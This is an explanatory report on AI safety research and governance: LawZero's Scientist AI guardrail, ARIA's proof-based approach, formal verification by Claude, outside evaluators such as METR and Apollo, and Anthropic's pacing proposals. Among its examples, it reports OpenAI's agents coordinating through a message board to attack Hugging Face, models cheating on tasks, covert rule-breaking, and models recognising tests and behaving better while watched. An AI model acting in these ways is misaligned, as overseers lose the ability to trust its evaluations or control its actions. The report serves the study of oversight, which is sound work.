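Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train models in much the same way and then add safeguards. Two programmes would instead change the design to give a mathematical reason to expect safe behaviour. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit in Montreal, wants to build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, supports work on machine-checked proofs that a system will stay within agreed limits.

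### Scientist AI

LawZero launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that LawZero planned to grow to more than 200 staff and that the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to support it.

Bengio blames misalignment largely on the usual way of training models, in which either pre-training or post-training might produce goals that nobody chose. A model can pick up drives such as self-preservation by imitating people in pre-training, and rewards for approval in post-training can teach it to influence people.

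His team described an alternative called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The design has two parts. A *world model* forms theories about what caused the available observations, and an *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory has a weight, which follows from Bayes' rule:

weight after evidence = weight before × probability of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ total for all theories.

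Suppose theories A and B start with equal weight, and the evidence is nine times as likely under A as under B. A ends up with a weight of 0.9 and B with 0.1. The inference machine then averages the theories' answers using these weights.

No computer could list every possible theory about the world, so the design relies on a neural network to approximate the result. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the newer version, in which a "Predictor" estimates the probability that a statement is true. For harder questions, an "Explainer" generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities too.

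Two features are meant to keep goals out of the system. The first is how it treats text. If a web page claims a mushroom is edible, the training data records only that the page made the claim. The Predictor must separately estimate whether the mushroom is edible. People can then ask what is true instead of what a person would probably say. Bengio and colleagues expect this to also give some protection against instructions hidden in web pages, because the system would treat them as something somebody wrote, not as orders.

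The second feature is that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose it forecasts a run on a bank, and customers who read the forecast rush to withdraw their money. If developers rewarded forecasts that came true, the Predictor could learn to make forecasts that cause the events they describe. Scientist AI would therefore train on a fixed set of data, and developers would not be allowed to choose between versions based on what happened after release. They could still add those events to a later version's training data as ordinary observations.

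### A guardrail with numbers

LawZero wants to use Scientist AI to speed up research and as a guardrail on other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the chance that the action causes a specified harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

Suppose an agent at a water-treatment plant proposes changing the chemical dose. Theory A is that the sensors are working, and theory B is that one of them is faulty.

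| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sensors work | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B: a sensor is faulty | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.060 |
| Average | | | 0.069 |

If the limit is 0.1, the action passes. A more cautious rule would reject any action that exceeds the limit under at least one plausible theory. If "plausible" means a weight of at least 0.05, theory B counts, and the guardrail blocks the change because 0.6 is above the limit.

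The cautious rule protects people if B is true, but it also blocks more harmless actions. With hundreds of theories, almost any action will look harmful under at least one of them, so how much the guardrail blocks depends heavily on where the designer sets the cut-off for plausibility. If the cut-off were 0.15 instead of 0.05, the guardrail would exclude theory B and allow the change.

The guardrail in the 2026 paper measures how much risk an answer adds compared with giving no answer. If *p* is the chance of harm, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and

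added risk = ln(odds if released) − ln(odds if withheld).

For the plant, the chance of harm is 0.069 with the change and 0.01 without it, which gives an added risk of about 2.0. A limit of 1 would block the change, even though the average was below 0.1. If the chance of harm without the change were 0.05, the added risk would be only about 0.34, and the change would pass. This method assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice, which may be false in a medical emergency. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

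Small risks can also add up. Ten answers that each add 0.3 would all pass a limit of 1, but together they could add 3, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 20. The two innocent-looking questions about starting a car without its key pose a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the total, but their rule for single answers does not guarantee that the system stays within it, so developers would have to establish that for each use.

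### What the safety theorem proves

Even if training rewards only honest prediction, it could by chance produce a Predictor that misjudges danger in a harmful way. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

To define *R*, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into groups whose members fit the training objective about equally well. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

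They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training favours Predictors that cause harm.

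The theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions of these quantities, so the main question is how large they are. The chatbot figure is weak evidence, because a neural network's errors are often related. A Predictor that could not recognise manipulation in friendly language might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one Predictor in a thousand had this flaw, *R* would be at least one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume that errors are independent and that the figure is only an illustration. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate *R* or *C* in practice. Experiments could show that *R* is too large, but could not by themselves certify that it is small.

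The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its argument rests on assumptions and leaves out, among other things, deliberate misuse and honest one-off mistakes.

LawZero does not appear to have published a working prototype of Scientist AI. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the component that labels the training data, but no finished algorithm, and it leaves much of the testing to future work. Some of LawZero's experiments use existing models. In one, language models could recognise certain kinds of noise added to their activations. Developers use one of these kinds during training, so LawZero discusses whether recognising it could let a model tell that it was being trained.

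### Whether predictors would stay predictors

A short program could turn an honest predictor into an agent. It might query the predictor about which of 100 actions would probably make the most money, carry out that action, and repeat. The whole system would then have a goal, even though the predictor still had none.

Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantee does not prevent this. In their design, any goals would be in ordinary code that people can inspect, and the guardrail would check the actions. This is an advantage over searching for a hidden goal among billions of weights, but the design does not protect against somebody who copies the predictor and removes the guardrail.

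LawZero now wants to build agents on top of the predictor. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that Bengio believes they can do this without losing the safety guarantees. The July paper doesn't establish that this is possible, and treats the safety of such agents as a separate problem.

A predictor might also develop goals without anyone adding them. Bengio replies in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. (ELK, eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it believes.) This is the same rarity argument that supports the theorem, so it has the same weakness. The Explainer should help because it must state its reasoning in words people can check, but a model could still hold beliefs it never expresses.

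*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a different objection. Bengio's team had acknowledged that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees, but a guardrail that intelligent would leave no clear reason to use the untrusted system. The paper also proves that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model. The proof relies on a specially constructed language model, so it rules out a filter that works perfectly for every model but gives little indication of how often a real filter would fail.

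One answer is that companies already have untrusted agents and customers who pay for them. A guardrail could make those agents safer, though it might take a lot of computing power. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. If a guardrail were as large as the agent and checked every step, it might use as much as the agent does.

Customers are also likely to pay more for an agent that finishes a job than for a system that predicts whether the job will succeed. LawZero argues that honesty and accuracy reinforce each other, so users would not have to give up accuracy for safety, but even a very accurate predictor can be less useful than an agent. LawZero can work on a less profitable design because donors fund it, and because it plans for its system to work alongside other companies' agents, the system doesn't have to replace them.

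Timing may be a bigger problem than sales. According to Wiblin, critics think frontier AI is advancing so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. LawZero started with $40 million, while frontier developers spend billions of dollars on chips. The objection applies even if LawZero never sells an agent, because a guardrail has to keep up with the agents it checks.

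### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues used the name "guaranteed safe AI" in a 2024 paper for a family of designs with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.

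A safety case can rest on test results and expert judgement, but this approach requires a proof.

Imagine a controller for a cold store that keeps medicines near a target temperature. In the world model, the controller removes a fifth of any error each minute, and outside conditions can add up to 1 degree in either direction. If *x* is the current error in degrees, the error one minute later is at most

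0.8 × |*x*| + 1.

The specification is that the error must never exceed 10 degrees. If the error starts at 5 degrees or less, then after a minute it is at most 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5 degrees. The same calculation applies to every later minute, so the error never reaches 10. This arithmetic covers an unlimited number of possible futures, which no set of tests could do.

Finding an argument that a complicated system meets its specification is hard, but checking one can be much easier. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme of the same name, relies on this difference. AI systems would search for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that shows the specification holds, and a small trusted program would check it, so people would not need to trust the AI that found it.

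### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, quotes ARIA as saying the programme has £59 million in funding. ARIA originally planned to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

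The programme had three areas: tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and applications. In November 2025 ARIA stopped the second phase of the machine-learning area shortly before the deadline for applying. Dalrymple, who then led the programme, told ARIA (2025) that he would probably have selected no team, because he expected frontier developers to produce many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann says ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools area.

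The programme's political aim changed too. Ammann writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It starts with cybersecurity and may later cover power grids, medical devices and scientific models.

These were sensible responses to fast progress, but they also changed what the programme could show about AI safety. The original plan would have put a verified check between a powerful AI and the world, whereas the current one mainly uses AI to produce software and other systems that people can trust. Such systems would make cyberattacks harder, including attacks by AI, but they would not stop a developer from releasing an unverified agent.

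ARIA's results are harder to judge than its plans. Ammann's plan describes successful demonstrations as a goal for the programme's lifetime and does not report a finished one. The plan's main evidence that the approach can work comes from HACMS, an earlier American military programme. The programme's attackers repeatedly tried to break into systems with verified parts, including a helicopter that could carry people, and the verified parts withstood the attacks. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all its money for tools but still had some left for applications. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites new proposals at any time, though it expects to fund only a few.

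### What machine-checked proof can now do

The best evidence for ARIA's revised plan comes from outside the programme. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. As Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains, such proofs used to take years of expert effort, which made them impractical for most software.

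The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of generated inputs. This method, called fuzzing, can try only a small sample of possible inputs. A 64-megabyte file contains more than 500 million bits, so there are more than 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible files of that size. Claude turned the existing tests into statements about every input up to the limit, then proved them.

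For example, suppose a program reads a file of *n* bytes, one at a time. Its counter starts at 0, goes up by 1 after each byte, and stops the program when it reaches *n*. The program can therefore never read past the end of the file, whatever the file contains. Real libraries need far longer proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A typical program with 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction.

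People could not read all that, but a proof checker called Rocq can check each step. In the same work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in the widely used library libexpat, could make a program write outside its memory.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. They show that the test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The output could still be wrong, for example if a library opened a photograph and displayed the wrong picture.

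Some of these limits are already shrinking. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the two companies believe is the first published proof of its kind for a complete x86 program running on Linux. Claude also proved that part of the Linux kernel handles compressed data as a published standard requires, which is a much stronger result than proving that it doesn't crash.

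That proof was possible because somebody had already written an exact standard, which is usually not the case. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that, as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but the argument is sound. A proof checker can reject a faulty proof, but it cannot detect that the specification left out something users care about.

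The libraries are also ordinary software, and the project proved nothing about Claude's own behaviour. Ammann thinks even a direct proof about a neural network that controls a power grid may be infeasible, so ARIA is interested in certificates that AI can learn to find.

Verified software could still help contain AI agents, since an agent that cannot exploit a memory error has one less way out of its sandbox. It would have helped less with the shared message board that OpenAI's agents used before they attacked Hugging Face, because a proof that a service never crashes does not stop agents from using it to cooperate.

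### Why effects in the world are harder to prove

A program has an exact meaning because the processor's designers define what each instruction does, and a proof can build on those definitions. No such definition exists for how a patient's body or a crowd will react.

For software that designs proteins for new medicines, Claude might prove that the program never reads outside its memory. It would need an accurate model of human biology to prove that a particular protein is harmless, and a model of everyone who might obtain the protein to prove that nobody will misuse it. Each proof would depend more than the last on scientific estimates that could be wrong.

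The cold store has the same problem on a small scale. Suppose somebody leaves the door open, which adds 3 degrees each minute instead of the 1 degree the model allows. Starting from an error of 5, the temperature is off by 7 degrees after one minute, then 8.6, then 9.9, and it passes 10 in the fourth minute. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes that the door stays shut.

Scientist AI depends on its model of the world too. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio's 2025 proposal did not explicitly define what the model should cover, so it may have to include people's minds and social lives. The safety theorem measures risk by what the training data support rather than by what is true, so even a perfect Predictor could miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

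Defining harm is just as difficult. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition good enough to survive strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say theirs need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the Predictor is not trained to get around it. The Predictor can also consider several readings of an ambiguous definition and allow for the dangerous ones. This is a good answer for the Predictor, but the agent whose plans the guardrail checks may well look for loopholes. If it can propose thousands of plans until one passes, it puts the definition under the same kind of optimisation pressure.

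ARIA's answer is to start with systems that people can model fairly well and to be explicit about uncertainty. Its tools are meant to handle both known and unknown probabilities. Ammann also wants monitors that compare what is happening with what the model allows. In the cold store, a monitor would detect an error of 7 degrees after the first minute, when the model allows at most 5, and could switch on backup cooling about two minutes before the medicines were at risk. But this works only because temperature is easy to measure and the store warms up slowly. An AI system that gradually won people's trust to mislead them might give no clear reading until the harm was done.

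## Outside evaluators and audits

Claims about frontier models rest mostly on tests, because machine-checked proofs do not yet cover the behaviour of any such model. Developers run most of these tests themselves and have a financial interest in the results. Outside evaluators measure what a model can do, check whether its developer keeps its promises, and inform the public or a government. They usually have no power to stop a release, so their work reduces risk only if someone acts on the findings.

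### Who evaluates, and who pays

METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents, mainly studies whether models can work on their own for long periods, speed up AI research or escape human control. It relies on donations and took no fee for its 2026 investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to models and free computing to run them. This free access is valuable, and a company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw it.

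METR, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5 before its release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. It found many cases of cheating and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

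Apollo Research, based in London, looks for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. It started in 2023 with funding from charitable grants, and developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have let it test models before release.

The taxpayer-funded UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, how easily their safeguards fail, and whether they might escape control. It cannot legally force a developer to hand over a model, so it depends on voluntary agreements.

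Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and focuses on national security risks. Testing by the US government is also voluntary, and developers can submit advanced models up to 30 days before public release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). IFP, a US think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. More funding would not settle what CAISI should measure, however. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, objected that there are no agreed tests for loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that CAISI would develop the tests with the companies it was measuring.

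### METR's time horizon

When a model's benchmark score rises from 60% to 70%, it is hard to say what the model can now do that it couldn't before. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's answer, which is to rate each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in that human time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. This differs from how long the model can run, since AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people.

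METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. METR then runs the model six times on each task, scores the results and checks for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task, the curve can be written as

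chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)*ᵏ*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values that best fit the model's successes and failures. Suppose they are *h* = 2 hours and *k* = 1:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The shorter figure is more relevant to a user who needs reliable work.

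The curve also doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon has grown quickly:

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
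| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About one work week |

The last figure comes from a new set of longer tasks, which METR introduced in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026; R&D is research and development). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows roughly tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold when it doubled every seven months.

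### Where the time horizon stops being informative

To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the estimate literally. In May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had.

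The new tasks raise that ceiling, but hiring several experts to spend weeks on each task is expensive, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the earlier data and found that systematic errors in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a reported horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than the figure for any one model.

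*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A more practical objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They have clear instructions, need little background knowledge, and produce results that software can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Forecasts based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. The gap is too large to ignore, although the comparison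 is rough. Naam derives the forecasts from a different index of model capabilities, and some of the tasks that employees set may have been impossible.

METR has found a similar weakness. It asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged the results. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar", but METR did not consider any of the designs good enough to use. A horizon of a work week is good evidence that a model can do long, checkable programming tasks. It is much weaker evidence of whether the model can choose a promising line of research, which matters more for recursive self-improvement.

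### What tests can miss

One success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong instructions or tools. METR tries to reduce this problem by using a small set of practice tasks to adjust the software around a model before the main test. Rare behaviour is also hard to rule out. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one in 1,000 conversations. An evaluator who runs 300 tests has about a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet a million real conversations would produce about 1,000 incidents.

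This problem is worse when a model recognises a test, because it may behave well only while being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo reported an attempt to train models not to break rules covertly. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Further experiments showed that thinking this made them less likely to act covertly, so at least part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

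How often a model mentions being tested is not a reliable measure of how well it can recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute tested a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding assistant inside an imitation AI laboratory. The model raised the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could tell tests from real use when the researchers asked them to. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo no longer considered its own tests reliable evidence of alignment. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, METR worried that Opus 4.6's recognition of tests might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment.

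Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic, reading a model's reasoning, or examining records of real use. The last two need the developer's cooperation, and the written reasoning might omit the part that matters.

Evaluators also have little time. A time horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one or two weeks, partly because people have to check suspicious runs by hand. Thirty days is enough for that, but not for a long laboratory study of biological risk. METR lacks the capacity to test every model, and in mid-2026 it still had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Testing a model just before public release is also too late to prevent harm during training or internal use, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

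### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a frontier developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to having them in September 2026 and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. The evaluators are meant to check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's arrangement is somewhat weaker because it is voluntary, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisors away.

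Amodei wrote that by November the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. The clearest example of what deep access can produce is a METR study that started before his September essay. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study ran inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and used the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and the use of AI.

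METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the rate was 1.9 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

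Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since publishing ways to speed up research could intensify the race. But the cuts also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts it as a condition of getting the report, but suggests that Congress should demand the full version. Giving the full version confidentially to a government would protect the trade secrets and still let someone other than METR examine the evidence.

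### METR's questions about the Risk Reports

METR has also reviewed what Anthropic's Risk Reports say about automated research. For the February 2026 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because it had other evidence, including its own tests. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

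The disagreement over the August report mattered more. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

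The distinction matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold in July. Cotra's own reading of the later assessment is that the company has crossed it.

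These reviews are good evidence that outside evaluation can improve what the public knows. METR found a counting error, weak reasoning and an important difference between the public and private versions. But Anthropic had already released the models, and METR could only publish its objections.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term Trump prefers for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies should establish for frontier models:

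1. Internal controls that monitor capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

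The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no regulatory requirements and has no penalties of its own. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

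The third layer could still matter, because it commits companies such as Meta and xAI to outside assessment in principle. Its value depends largely on how much access the auditors get. An auditor who can try to get past a monitoring system will learn more than one who checks only whether it is switched on, but companies can legally give their auditors little access.

### Grading the developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, publishes an AI Safety Index that compares companies rather than individual models. For the December 2025 edition, it collected public documents and companies' survey answers and organised them into 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. A panel of independent experts then graded each company. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google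 DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control superintelligent AI.

The index rewards openness, so a company that does good work in secret will score badly, and one that publishes an impressive policy may score well before anyone knows whether the company follows it. The institute also campaigns, which gives companies a reason to dispute its choice of indicators, though the experts set the grades. The December 2025 edition came out before the attack on Hugging Face and before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so its grades are a poor guide to how the companies compare a year later.

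## Proposals to slow the frontier

Testing frontier models and making them safer takes time, so the faster developers improve their models, the further safety work can fall behind. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing capability progress, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for this in two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and a sequel in November.

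### Why Amodei changed his mind

Campaigners called for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra months. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

He changed his view in 2026, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He believes this was mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. METR's later study inside Anthropic gave this some support.

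The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but Amodei worries about agents that are just as misaligned and more capable. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a group of such agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one well-informed person's forecast, and it is much harder to check than the claim about speed.

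Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Researchers would spend the time working on alignment using current models, which are now capable enough to show what can go wrong in training. The public would also have longer to decide how society should use AI.

### Three steps and five principles

The September essay proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators to check whether it kept its promises about pacing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

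In November Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and let the government block training, internal use or release |
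| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access to check that safeguards are adequate and work as described |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones |
| Pacing the frontier | Block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security |

Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's further condition that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

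The last principle resembles Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, but a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals. It could still be unclear whether a model had reached a threshold, which was a problem with that policy too.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects that disputed decisions of this kind will be unavoidable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he still supports giving the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work. But he would rather pace development by capping the computing power companies use for AI research.

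### How a waiting period would work

Recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. For years, Anthropic has used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor without human involvement, and the successor would do the same. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

He proposes a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

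Developers produce many intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, so the law would have to define when the waiting period begins. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that the developer send an auditor a *hash*, a short code calculated from a checkpoint's exact weights. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. If the developer changed the weights, the hash would no longer match.

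In this scheme, the developer can keep training the model during the wait. Blocking training too would slow progress more, but annawang fears that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example if a new model could counter one that was already causing damage.

### What Anthropic has undertaken

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it immediately, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei calls the wait an experiment, so Anthropic could end it.

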